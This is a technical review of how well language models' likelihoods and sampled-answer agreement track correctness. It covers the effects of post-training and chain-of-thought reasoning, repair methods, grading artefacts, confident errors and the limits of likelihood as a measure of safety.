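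p(candidate) × (1 − g + s·g)

For the question about the Australian parliament, a response that opens with "Canberra" will almost certainly fall in the top class, so its multiplier is 0.64. The multiplier is 1 for a response that opens with "Sydney", and 0.71 for one that opens with "In" if 80% of such responses go on to name Canberra.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the model could make this adjustment if g were available at every step. This shows that the adjustment is easy to represent, but it is still a conjecture that the model would learn it in training.

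The explanation implies that a base model should be calibrated over meanings on questions that resemble its training text and for which it can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will divide among the classes. Researchers can check this ability to predict without an answer key, because the model does not have to predict which class is right. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, because the training text may favour the wrong answer.

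### What breaks the calibration

Three predictions follow. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Post-training may break this calibration when it optimizes something other than cross-entropy. *Chain-of-thought* reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, may also break it, because a model often cannot predict from a hard question what answer its reasoning will reach.

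Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (primary-school level) and OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition level). For each question, they sampled 50 responses at a temperature of 1. They asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, on the maths problems only, a chain of thought. Where answers varied in wording, a separate language model extracted and grouped them. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of the ECE.

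Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Their calibration error did not vary with their accuracy, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. The errors of three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on OpenMathInstruct show the contrast:

| Response style | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
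| Short answer | 0.02–0.03 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Full sentence | 0.02–0.03 | 0.49–0.51 |
| Chain of thought | 0.20–0.23 | 0.10–0.15 |

A calibration error of 0.94 requires nearly all samples to agree and nearly all of the agreed answers to be wrong. This is so extreme that a problem with the format of these short answers may have contributed. The post-trained models are better calibrated with a chain of thought partly because they get more problems right. A model that is always certain has a calibration error equal to its error rate, so higher accuracy leaves less room for overconfidence.

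A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B helps separate the effect of the training objective from that of post-training in general. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were both trained to minimise cross-entropy, and both were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which had gone through a further stage of training, was clearly miscalibrated. This stage, direct preference optimization, raises the probability of responses that judges preferred relative to ones they rejected. It is not strictly reinforcement learning, but Nakkiran and colleagues expect both to have the same effect for the same reason.

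Post-training can also make a model more sensitive to how the user words the question. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrases of the same questions. The base model was well calibrated on individual paraphrases, while the chat model's answers depended more on the phrasing.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, explain why reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers pushes towards certainty. Say that, as far as the model can tell, one of two answers is right with a probability of 0.7. If it gives that answer with probability u, its expected reward is

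0.7u + 0.3(1 − u) = 0.3 + 0.4u

This keeps rising until u = 1, whereas cross-entropy is lowest at u = 0.7. If every question has one fixed answer and the model could learn all of them, certainty in the right answer is best under both objectives. The objectives differ on questions the model cannot resolve, which is where a user most needs a warning.

Chain-of-thought reasoning instead made the base models underconfident. When they worked through a GSM8K problem 50 times, the most common answer was almost always right, but many of the responses often disagreed with it. For example, if 30 of the 50 responses give the right number and the rest give various other answers, the semantic confidence is 0.60. If this happened on every problem, accuracy would be 100% and the calibration error would be 0.40.

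To test the condition directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights on each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, directly from a GSM8K question, how the original model's answers would be distributed. Where these predictions were accurate, the original model was well calibrated. The predictions were poor and the calibration error was high for all the chain-of-thought responses and for the smallest model's full-sentence responses. This is little more than a correlation, based on 15 data points from one model family and one set of problems. But the same base models were calibrated on maths when they answered immediately, so the subject matter alone cannot explain the failures.

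### Scoring an answer after reasoning

Semantic confidence comes from many chains of thought. The probability of the answer tokens after a single chain is a different quantity, as in the earlier example of 101 times 3. In symbols, the probability of an answer given the question alone is

P(y | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(y | x, r), over all chains r

When a model reasons before answering, the likelihood of its final tokens mostly reflects whether they agree with the reasoning. Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning chains conclude A and 40% conclude B, and after each chain the model repeats its conclusion with probability 0.99. The repeated answer has an NLL of 0.01 nats after either kind of chain, but the probability of A given the question alone is about 0.60, which corresponds to 0.51 nats.

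In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) measured this in models that take both images and text. Their ranking score is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. On MathVista, a set of maths questions with pictures, the likelihood of the answer scored 0.43 for the version of Qwen3-VL 8B that answered directly and 0.01 for the version trained to reason, although accuracy rose from 64% to 80%. The score for agreement among ten sampled answers rose from 0.35 to 0.77.

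They then tested the cause by editing the reasoning. In 3,900 cases from OK-VQA, a set of questions that combine images with general knowledge, the reasoning mentioned the model's answer outright. Welch and colleagues replaced each mention with a mask and scored the same answer again:

| What the model saw before the answer | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| Question only | 0.50 |
| Question and reasoning | 0.14 |
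| Reasoning with the answer masked | 0.48 |
| Reasoning with random tokens masked | 0.21 |

The answer was identical in the last three rows, so a change in accuracy cannot explain the recovery. Reasoning length does not explain the inflated likelihoods either, since longer chains were associated with lower confidence. The masking result is less clear on maths, where masking random tokens also hurt the ranking, probably because it removed steps the solution needed.

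These experiments cover only models that process images, but *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that text-only models also become more confident after reasoning, especially when they are wrong. Even without reasoning, instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier output than when the user supplies it, according to research cited in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026).

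Agreement between samples is therefore the safer signal for a model that reasons, although it became less useful on a pet-breed identification task, where reasoning did not improve accuracy. On MathVista, agreement ranked answers well, which is compatible with the underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found. If every right answer gets 60% agreement and every wrong one gets 30%, the ranking is perfect even though both figures are badly calibrated.

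### Restoring calibration after post-training

The simplest repair is to raise the temperature. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests. This worked because training had concentrated the model's probability on the responses with the highest reward, and a higher temperature spreads it out again. The paper warns that more intensive training might cause distortions that no temperature can undo.

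Temperature changes a model's level of confidence far more than it changes how questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model answers two questions with two options each, and the options' logits differ by 1 on the first question and by 3 on the second. At a temperature of 1, the model's confidence is 0.73 on the first and 0.95 on the second. A temperature of 2.5 lowers these to 0.60 and 0.77, but the order stays the same. Temperature never changes the order when all the questions have two options, so adjusting it cannot help if the model is more confident in its errors than in its right answers.

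Choosing a temperature normally requires a set of questions with known answers. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model instead of known answers, because it tends to be less overconfident than the post-trained model. An earlier method fitted the temperature only on questions where the two models give the same answer. Including the questions where they disagree at full weight can raise the temperature so much that the post-trained model becomes underconfident, but Luo and colleagues found that including a moderate share of them can improve calibration. Their method weights each of these questions by how strongly the post-trained model's own base model and other pretrained models support its answer.

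Other researchers change the training itself. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, add a second reward to the usual one for correctness. For each question, the model generates eight responses, and a judge decides which of them agree in meaning. A right response earns more the more of the others agree with it, and a wrong response earns more the fewer do:

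extra reward = share that agree, if the response is right; 1 − share that agree, if it is wrong

If three of the eight responses are wrong and all give the same answer, each agrees with two of the other seven and gets a reward of 0.71. If they give three different answers, each gets 1. A reward for correctness alone would be the same in both cases, so a model can learn to repeat one wrong answer as consistently as a right one.

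Yu and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts, and tested them on that set and three others. They converted semantic entropy to a confidence with the formula exp(−SE). The table gives the average ECE, followed by the average AUROC:

| Model | Before training | Correctness reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 / 0.75 | 0.19 / 0.77 | 0.11 / 0.83 |
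| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.26 / 0.79 | 0.26 / 0.78 | 0.11 / 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 / 0.74 | 0.21 / 0.75 | 0.13 / 0.80 |

Average accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the accuracy from training on correctness alone. The correctness reward is still necessary, because Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA fell to about 3% with the agreement reward alone. The gains held under four other ways of estimating confidence from the samples, with one small exception.

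The results do not show that the method restores the base model's calibration. All three models had already been post-trained, the study does not compare them with their pretrained versions, and the correctness reward alone did little further damage to calibration. The ECE figures are also on a different scale from those of Nakkiran and colleagues. When a model's answers split 75 to 25 between two classes, exp(−SE) is 0.57, while semantic confidence is 0.75. The rise in AUROC is stronger evidence because it does not depend on this conversion.

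Some methods train the model to state its confidence in its output, without using the likelihoods. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) rewards the stated confidence using the Brier score, a proper scoring rule based on squared error. Yu and colleagues applied this method to their three models, and for each one the average AUROC was lower than that of semantic entropy measured on the model before training.

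Gao and colleagues instead apply the Brier score to the answer probabilities that the model computes after its reasoning, which Welch and colleagues found so unreliable. They score each chain separately, because scoring the average over several chains would reward chains whose probabilities are wrong individually but right on average. For example, if an answer is right 60% of the time, one chain might give it a probability of 1 and another 0.2. These average to the correct 0.6, but a user who sees only one of the chains is misled.

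They tested this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question, using four models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters. They compared the method with standard reinforcement learning on correctness, fitting a temperature for both. With the best possible cut-off and an allowed error rate of 20% on accepted questions, the new method raised the share of questions a system could accept by 12 to 38 percentage points. On tasks that involved checking proposed maths answers, the ranking sometimes improved while accuracy over all the questions fell. In all of these tests the model chose from a fixed set of labels, so each answer had only one wording. The method has not yet been tested on free-form answers, where different wordings compete.

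## Whether likelier answers are more often correct

Most of the AUROC figures so far come from comparing answers to different questions. People also use likelihood to pick the best of several answers to one question, to tune how a model generates text, and to choose between models. A score that works well for comparing answers to different questions can fail at these other uses.

### Four comparisons

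Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, distinguish four versions of the question:

- Across the questions in a dataset, is a model right more often on those where its response is likelier?
- Across several responses to one question, are the likelier responses more often right?
- Across the settings of one decoding method, do settings that produce likelier responses also produce more right ones?
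- Across decoding methods, do methods that produce likelier responses also produce more right ones?

Zenn and Geiping tested eight decoding methods, which are procedures for generating a response from the model's probabilities. Four adjust the probabilities one token at a time: sampling at a low temperature, and top-k, top-p and ε-sampling, which exclude unlikely tokens. Two search for the most likely whole response: beam search, and best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the most likely one. The last two, scalable power sampling and power-SMC, approximately draw whole responses from the *power distribution*, which raises each response's likelihood to a power α greater than 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1.

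The models were base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3, with at most 8 billion parameters. They answered up to 500 questions from each of six benchmarks: MATH500 (competition maths), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (only the algebra, anatomy and astronomy questions), MedQA (medical exams), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and IFEval (following instructions, such as a required format or length). The likelihood covers the whole response of up to 3,072 tokens, including the step-by-step working requested in most prompts.

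### Across questions

For the first comparison, Zenn and Geiping sorted each model's responses by log-likelihood into ten equal bins, then correlated each bin's average log-likelihood with its accuracy. For the base version of Qwen3 8B, the correlation was nearly perfect on MATH500 and weaker but positive on GPQA, HumanEval, MedQA and MMLU. On IFEval it was negative, so the likelier responses followed the instructions less often.

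The other base models also had negative correlations on IFEval, while post-trained models had small positive ones there and mostly positive ones elsewhere. The decoding method made little difference. Zenn and Geiping suggest that the base models may have seen few examples of instruction following. Length is a less likely explanation, because ranking responses by likelihood per token gave similar correlations overall.

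Correlations between bin averages can make a weak signal look strong. Suppose accuracy rises steadily from 50% in the least likely bin to 59% in the most likely one, and the bins are evenly spaced in log-likelihood. The correlation is 1, but using an answer's bin to predict whether it is correct gives an AUROC of only 0.53. A correlation near 1 shows that accuracy rises steadily with likelihood, but not by how much. Rank correlations on individual responses showed the same pattern across models and datasets, with less extreme values.

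Post-trained models had the more consistent correlations, although base models are often better calibrated. These findings are compatible because a correlation measures something closer to ranking than to calibration. Most of the prompts also asked for reasoning, and Nakkiran and colleagues found base models poorly calibrated when they reason.

The likelihood signal was stronger where the models were more accurate. Across all combinations of model, dataset and decoding method, the strength of the signal correlated with accuracy at 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. The combinations cluster by dataset, and there were only six datasets, so some other difference between the datasets could explain much of this correlation. If the link is real, likelihood is least useful for detecting errors on the tasks where models make the most of them.

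In an experiment that fits this pattern, *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) used a small model's confidence to decide which questions to pass to a larger model. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, a hard multilingual test, the small models got about 80% or more of the questions wrong. Even among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence, the error rate was 63% for Qwen3, 77% for Gemma 3 and 86% for Llama 3.2. The larger models could correct only 16% to 22% of these confident errors, so passing on more questions would not have helped much.

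### Across responses to one question

When Zenn and Geiping compared 32 responses to the same question, sampled at a temperature of 0.25, the relationship between likelihood and correctness mostly disappeared. On five of the six benchmarks, the correlations for individual questions were spread evenly around zero. Only MATH500 had a clearly positive average. Correlations also tended to be higher on questions that the model usually answered correctly, though with a lot of variation.

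Likelihood can predict correctness across questions without predicting it among responses to the same question. Suppose a model's responses to an easy question have NLLs between 10 and 20 nats and are right 90% of the time, while its responses to a hard question have NLLs between 40 and 60 nats and are right 20% of the time. Within each question, right and wrong responses have the same distribution of NLLs. Pooling all the responses gives an AUROC of 0.85, because a low NLL identifies the easy question. But choosing the most likely of several responses to either question is no better than choosing one at random.

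This matters for methods that combine several responses, such as *self-consistency*, which samples many responses and takes the most common final answer. Zenn and Geiping found that for ordinary low-temperature samples, weighting all responses equally in this vote generally worked better than giving likelier ones more weight.

### Across settings and methods

The comparison within a question also determines whether it helps to push a model towards likelier responses. Let f(y) be 1 if response y is right and 0 if it is wrong. Under the power distribution, the average of f is the model's accuracy on the question, and Zenn and Geiping show that its rate of change is

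d/dα E[f(y)] = Cov( f(y), ln p(y | x) )

The right-hand side is the covariance between correctness and log-likelihood among responses to the same question. Raising α therefore increases accuracy only if correct responses are more likely on average than incorrect ones. Suppose a question has three possible responses with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Setting α = 2 changes these to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. If the first response is correct, accuracy rises from 50% to 66%, but if the second is correct, it falls from 30% to 24%.

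Since the correlations within questions were mostly close to zero on average, there is little reason to expect likelier responses to be more accurate in general, and in the experiments they were not. Changing a method's setting almost always changed how likely its responses were, but the settings with likelier responses were less accurate about as often as they were more accurate.

Zenn and Geiping compared each method, at its best setting, with a baseline of sampling at a temperature of 0.25. Many methods beat the baseline on MATH500, but none did so reliably across models and benchmarks. The two power-sampling methods consistently found likelier responses, but these were not always more accurate. Methods that work one token at a time often gave responses that were less likely but more accurate. Beam search produced unusually long responses with a low likelihood, probably because the software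 they used divides each candidate's log-likelihood by its length. These responses were often less accurate.

The same limit affects attempts to improve a model using only its own probabilities. Zenn and Geiping fine-tuned base models on responses from best-of-N and the two power-sampling methods, without checking whether the responses were correct. This seemed to help on MATH500, where likelier answers are more often correct, but results elsewhere were mixed.

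### Why a confident model has errors that perplexity misses

These experiments show that likelihood can fail to identify right answers, but they leave open whether a better model would avoid the problem. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that, on one simple task, a model that is confident and accurate on some inputs must make errors on others that barely raise its perplexity.

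The prompt contains a string of bits and a stop symbol, and the model has to copy the string using greedy decoding. The theorem makes two main assumptions. First, the model is a transformer that processes text from left to right, and its positional encoding meets a technical condition called compactness, as most common encodings do. Second, there is an infinite string, α, such that for every N the model copies the first N bits correctly and gives each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than one half.

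The proof uses an earlier theorem about *continuity* in transformers. According to the theorem, for any tolerance ε there is a fraction δ such that two long prompts of equal length have output probabilities within ε of each other if they end in the same symbol and differ in less than δ of their positions.

Suppose β is α with one of its first N bits flipped. The two strings differ in a fraction 1/N of those positions, which is below δ once N is large enough, so the model's probabilities hardly change. For a small enough ε, each bit of α still has a probability above one half when the prompt contains β, so greedy decoding writes α again, which is now wrong at the flipped bit.

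Veličković and colleagues calculate perplexity on the correct copy of β. The model gives the flipped bit a low probability and every other bit a high one. Because perplexity averages over N bits, the penalty for the flipped bit shrinks towards zero as N grows. If the model is certain about every bit of α, the perplexity of β approaches 1, its best possible value, although the model never copies β correctly.

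For example, suppose a model copying a string of 1,000 bits assigns a probability of 0.999 to each bit it predicts and 0.001 to the flipped one. The NLL of the correct copy is 999 × 0.001 + 6.91 = 7.91 nats, or 0.0079 nats per bit. Its perplexity is 1.008, compared with 1.001 when the model copies α correctly.

The total NLL of the correct answer reflects the error in this example, since it is 7.91 nats instead of 1.00. But a user without the correct answer can only score what the model wrote. The wrong copy consists of 1,000 bits with a probability of 0.999 each, so its total NLL is 1.00 nats, and neither the total nor the average distinguishes it from a correct copy of α.

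Veličković and colleagues also tested the effect on a small transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits and on Gemma 3 4B. They compared strings of 0s with strings of 0s ending in a 1. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the final 1 correctly fell sharply, while the perplexities of the two strings moved closer together. The results for Gemma were noisy, partly because it sometimes tried to end its answer early.

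The theorem does not give the required string length, which for a given model could exceed that of any prompt people use. It also applies only to copying, and only to models that can copy at least one string of every length. Still, a long contract with one changed figure poses a similar risk, because an error in a single token has little effect on the average.

### Choosing between models by perplexity

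Developers often compare models by their perplexity on a set of reference answers. This can favour the less accurate model even when each answer is a single token. Veličković and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two options, always with the same confidence 1 − γ, and is right in a fraction a of cases. Its average NLL on the correct answers is

L = −a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ

A model with 70% accuracy and a confidence of 0.70 has an average NLL of 0.61 nats. A model with 80% accuracy and a confidence of 0.99 has an average NLL of 0.93 nats, so it has higher perplexity despite being more accurate. At the same confidence, it would need an accuracy of about 87% to match the first model's NLL.

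Perplexity can also improve while accuracy falls. A model that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.60 has an average NLL of 0.55 nats. If further training raises its confidence to 0.80, its perplexity will improve even if its accuracy falls to 77%.

These outcomes occur because perplexity is based on the logarithmic score, which rewards accurate probabilities and not just a correct top choice. Someone who needs trustworthy probabilities might reasonably prefer the first model in the example above, while someone who only needs answers would do better with the second. Adjusting the temperature would remove this trade-off here, because lowering the second model's confidence to 0.80 reduces its average NLL to 0.50 nats, below that of the first model.

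To see how often such reversals happen, Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. They trained it on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of similar length, log-perplexity and accuracy (measured by an F1 score) had a correlation of −0.94 across the copies, so choosing the copy with the lowest perplexity would have worked well. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive. The most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities because it was very confident, and confident errors raise perplexity sharply.

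### Length

Averaging the NLL over tokens dilutes errors, but summing it gives longer responses a higher NLL even when the model is equally confident in each token. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.95, a 10-token response has an NLL of 0.51 nats and a likelihood of 0.60, while a 100-token response has an NLL of 5.13 nats and a likelihood of 0.006. The perplexity is 1.05 in both cases.

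The more appropriate of the two scores depends on what the extra tokens do. If each token is a step in a calculation with a separate 5% chance of being wrong, the longer response is much less likely to be right, and the NLL reflects this. If the extra tokens only reflect a choice between equally good phrasings, the NLL penalises the response even though it is no less likely to be right.

Perplexity avoids this penalty but can hide a low probability on an important token. Suppose a response of 100 tokens includes a date with a probability of 0.05, and every other token has a probability of 0.99. Its perplexity is 1.04, lower than the 1.05 of a response with a probability of 0.95 on every token. Scoring responses by their least likely token would flag the date, but it would also flag an unusual adjective.

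Ielanskyi and colleagues compared scores with and without length normalisation on question answering, code and constrained writing. They combined the results into Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results against each other. Each game was a comparison of two scores on one combination of model and dataset. They conclude that length normalisation is harmful in nearly all the settings they tried. The exception was detecting prompts in which they had shuffled some of the words.

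Their results on question answering fit this conclusion less well. Semantic entropy was among the three best scores there in 56% of cases with length normalisation, but in only 12.5% without it. Length normalisation seems to be a poor default for the NLL of a single response, but the evidence for other scores is more mixed.

### How grading distorts the comparison

Length also affects the grading, and Santilli and colleagues show how this can distort AUROC. Suppose a grader makes errors that have nothing to do with the confidence score. Let s be the share of answers graded right that really are right, and t the share of answers graded wrong that really are wrong. Their derivation simplifies to

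measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (s + t − 1)

If s and t are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. All the AUROCs move towards 0.5, but they stay in the same order as long as s + t is greater than 1.

This protection disappears when the grader's errors depend on something that also affects the confidence score. Many studies grade answers by their word overlap with a short reference. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" gets full marks. The answer "The Australian parliament meets in Canberra" contains the reference, but only one of its six words matches. The F1 score, a common measure that balances these two facts, gives it 0.29. Researchers have used pass marks from 0.1 to 1.0 for such measures, so this correct answer would pass in some studies and fail in others.

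Suppose half of a model's answers are short and half are long, and half of each group are correct. A confidence score that depends only on length, and is higher for short answers, has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the grader marks 40% of the correct long answers as wrong, the measured AUROC rises to 0.60. The same error inflates the measured AUROC of the NLL, which also favours short answers, and would lower that of a score that favours long answers.

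In experiments with eight confidence scores, four models and four sets of questions, Santilli and colleagues found that the rankings of sequence likelihood and perplexity changed a lot with the grading method. An alternative method checks only how much of the reference answer appears in the model's answer. This removes the direct effect of length, but a model could pass by listing several guesses. Santilli and colleagues recommend grading with a language model, after checking it against human graders.

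Using a single judge still leaves considerable noise. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that the AUROC for one combination of model and dataset can have a standard deviation of up to 0.04 from the judging alone, which is as large as many of the differences between methods. Averaging over four judges halves that deviation, and using more than about ten reduces it little further.

Choosing the most favourable grading method helped other scores as well as G-NLL. The table shows how often each was among the three best on question answering:

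| Score | Average over judges | Most favourable grading |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44% |
| Probability of the least likely token | 12.5% | 50% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33% |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 25% | 38% |

A study that reports only one grading method could therefore present almost any of these scores as competitive. Tasks with an exact check, such as running the code a model wrote, avoid this problem. In these comparisons, all the scores did poorly on base models.

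### Confident errors

Even a score with a good AUROC can give high confidence to some wrong answers, and a user who relies on the score will miss these errors. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors on questions that the model can answer correctly, where mistakes are hard to explain.

Simhi and colleagues selected questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model answered correctly every time, both with greedy decoding and in several samples. They then asked the same questions in a different context. In one version, the user writes like a child who needs help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob are preparing for a test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. Some of the answers were now wrong. To decide which errors counted as confident, they chose the threshold that best separated right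 answers from wrong ones.

In the main results, which cover Mistral 7B, between 10% and 40% of the errors were above this threshold. Post-training made the model more confident in its wrong answers. In the child setting, about 20% of the base model's errors had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned model's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. These figures use only the probability of the first answer token, so they may miss uncertainty that appears later in the answer. But the researchers also found confident errors using semantic entropy, which considers whole answers.

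Confident errors overlapped between the two settings more than chance would predict. For a Llama model on TriviaQA, 27% of all the confident errors from the two settings appeared in both, compared with about 4% for equally large random selections of errors. The study excludes questions where the model has learned a wrong answer, so it does not show how common confident errors are overall.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined factual errors more broadly, using 22,267 questions. Few of the base models' errors had high confidence, but post-training raised the sequence confidence of thousands of errors to 0.95 or more. Sampling ten more answers often did not reveal these errors, because the post-trained models repeated the same false name or fact in 68% of cases. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in instruction-tuned ones. Yu and colleagues measured a much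 higher AUROC, 0.74 to 0.79, on three instruction-tuned models, and the choice of questions may explain the difference. Confident errors were most common on obscure subjects.

A model can also be confident because it lacks information that would lower its confidence. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested questions whose answers depend on a special definition of a term. When the definition was missing, disagreement among ten sampled answers predicted DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors with an AUROC of only 0.62, and the model's stated confidence did no better.

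It is unclear whether larger models make fewer confident errors. In the tests by Simhi and colleagues, Gemma 2 27B was at least as confident in its errors as the 9B version. Mikami and Yanaka (2026), in *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference*, found the opposite on a narrower task: deciding whether one Japanese sentence follows from another when the meaning depends on a small word such as *mo* ("also") or *shika* ("only"). Mikami and Yanaka converted the logits of the three possible labels into probabilities and used the highest as the model's confidence.

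Swallow 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 with further training on Japanese text, made 262 errors with a confidence above 0.95, while the 70B version made 96. Their overall accuracies were similar, at 72% and 70%, so the difference was not due to the larger model making fewer errors overall.

But more than 90% of the larger model's confident errors involved either pairs of sentences that look alike but differ in meaning, or presupposition, which is information that a sentence takes for granted. For example, "Taro might have come too" takes for granted that someone else came. The 70B model answered only 26% of the presupposition questions correctly. Its confidence helped identify errors on most of the test, but was much less helpful on the problems it consistently got wrong.

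### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Training might teach a model to detect these errors even if its output probabilities miss them. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten fairly small open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning.

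The researchers added a small set of trainable weights and a *probe*, which turns the final hidden state into a number between 0 and 1. They trained these to predict the probability that the original model gave to the right option for each question, then tested the models on topics left out of the training set.

Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the average correlation was 0.73. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 0.04 comes from asking the model for a number and the 0.73 comes from the probe.

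Yax and colleagues then asked what the probe had learned. They compared its predictions with accuracy and with *output consistency*, which measures how strongly the model concentrates its probability on a few options, whether or not they are right:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, its consistency is 0.88. The model's accuracy on the question is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

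On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, Qwen3.5 9B's predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On medical topics outside the training set, they correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model's predictions were far too high on many of the questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option.

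The same pattern appeared across models and datasets. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy on science or medicine, their predictions tracked consistency. Within the datasets, predictions were closer to accuracy when a question resembled the training questions and closer to consistency otherwise. Predictions came to match consistency early in training, and accuracy only later.

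One explanation is that the models learned how well they do on particular kinds of question, as an outside observer could from their past results. What they learned does not transfer to a new subject. Consistency can be used as a signal on any question, but a firmly held false belief can produce the same internal signal as a true one.

The probe did not simply copy the final output probabilities. When the researchers attached it halfway through the network, it still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy. Training gave the tested models little protection against confident errors on unfamiliar subjects, because their learned confidence on those subjects mostly reflected how concentrated their output probabilities already were. The study did not test larger models or models that reason before answering, which might learn something more general.

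## Why a likely response need not be a safe one

Reading likelihood as confidence makes sense if the training text is mostly right. No similar argument links likelihood to safety. A response's likelihood depends on what the model learned to write, which can include responses with harmful content or responses that cause harm when someone acts on them. Pretraining raises the likelihood of whatever is common in the documents, including abuse and bad advice. Safety training makes refusals more likely after harmful requests, but training that rewarded harmful answers would make those more likely instead. Even a refusal can be unsafe, for example when someone asks how to stop heavy bleeding.

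### One refusal, all refusals and all harmful responses

For a request that a model should refuse, researchers can measure the probability of one particular refusal, of a refusal in any words, or of any harmful response. Suppose a model gives "I can't help with that." a probability of 0.30 and all other refusals a total of 0.65. Harmful responses have a total of 0.001. The remaining 0.049 goes to responses that are harmless but don't refuse, such as a question about what the user needs. The NLL of the particular refusal is 1.20 nats, which makes the model look uncertain even though it refuses 95% of the time.

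The probability that a model refuses, summed over all wordings, is the probability of a semantic class. It does not determine the probability of harm, because some responses are neither refusals nor harmful. If further training moved 0.04 of the probability from harmless non-refusals to refusals, the refusal rate would rise from 95% to 99% without changing the probability of harm.

Scoring fixed responses does put limits on the probability of harm. If r is a harmless refusal and h is one harmful response to the request x, then

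P(h | x) ≤ P(any harmful response | x) ≤ 1 − P(r | x)

These limits are usually far apart. If h has a probability of 10⁻⁸ in the example, the probability of harm could be anywhere between 10⁻⁸ and 0.70. The probability of a single refusal can show on its own that harm occurs less than once in 100,000 responses only if it is above 0.99999.

### Rare harmful responses

Suppose a model always gives the same refusal, and a change to the model then makes it respond harmfully to one query in 100,000. Over a million queries, it would give about ten harmful responses. But the probability of the refusal falls only from 1 to 0.99999, so its NLL rises by 0.00001 nats, which can be smaller than the rounding errors in the low-precision arithmetic that many models use. If the model instead started writing "cannot" for "can't" half the time, the NLL of the original refusal would rise by 0.69 nats, with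 no effect on safety.

Sampling would probably miss the change too. A sample of 1,000 responses has a 99% chance of containing no harmful ones, and it takes about 300,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Scoring a harmful response can be much more sensitive. If the change raises the probability of one such response from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸, its NLL falls from 27.6 to 18.4 nats. Each value takes a single pass through the model, while a million samples from either version would probably not include that response. The best argument for using likelihood in safety testing is that it can detect changes in behaviour too rare to appear in a sample. However, the result covers only one wording. Its probability could rise because probability has shifted to it from other phrasings, even if harmful responses have become less common overall.

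Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a single response per request can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, and had another model judge the responses. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful response:

| Model | Greedy response | 10,000 samples |
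|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With greedy decoding, the smallest Llama model gave a harmful response to one request in six. The 8B Llama and Qwen look equally safe with greedy decoding but not after repeated sampling.

The figures for 10,000 samples may be too high, because they are very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm. The much lower figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that the judge's error rate was well below this on their responses, but the rate could differ from model to model.

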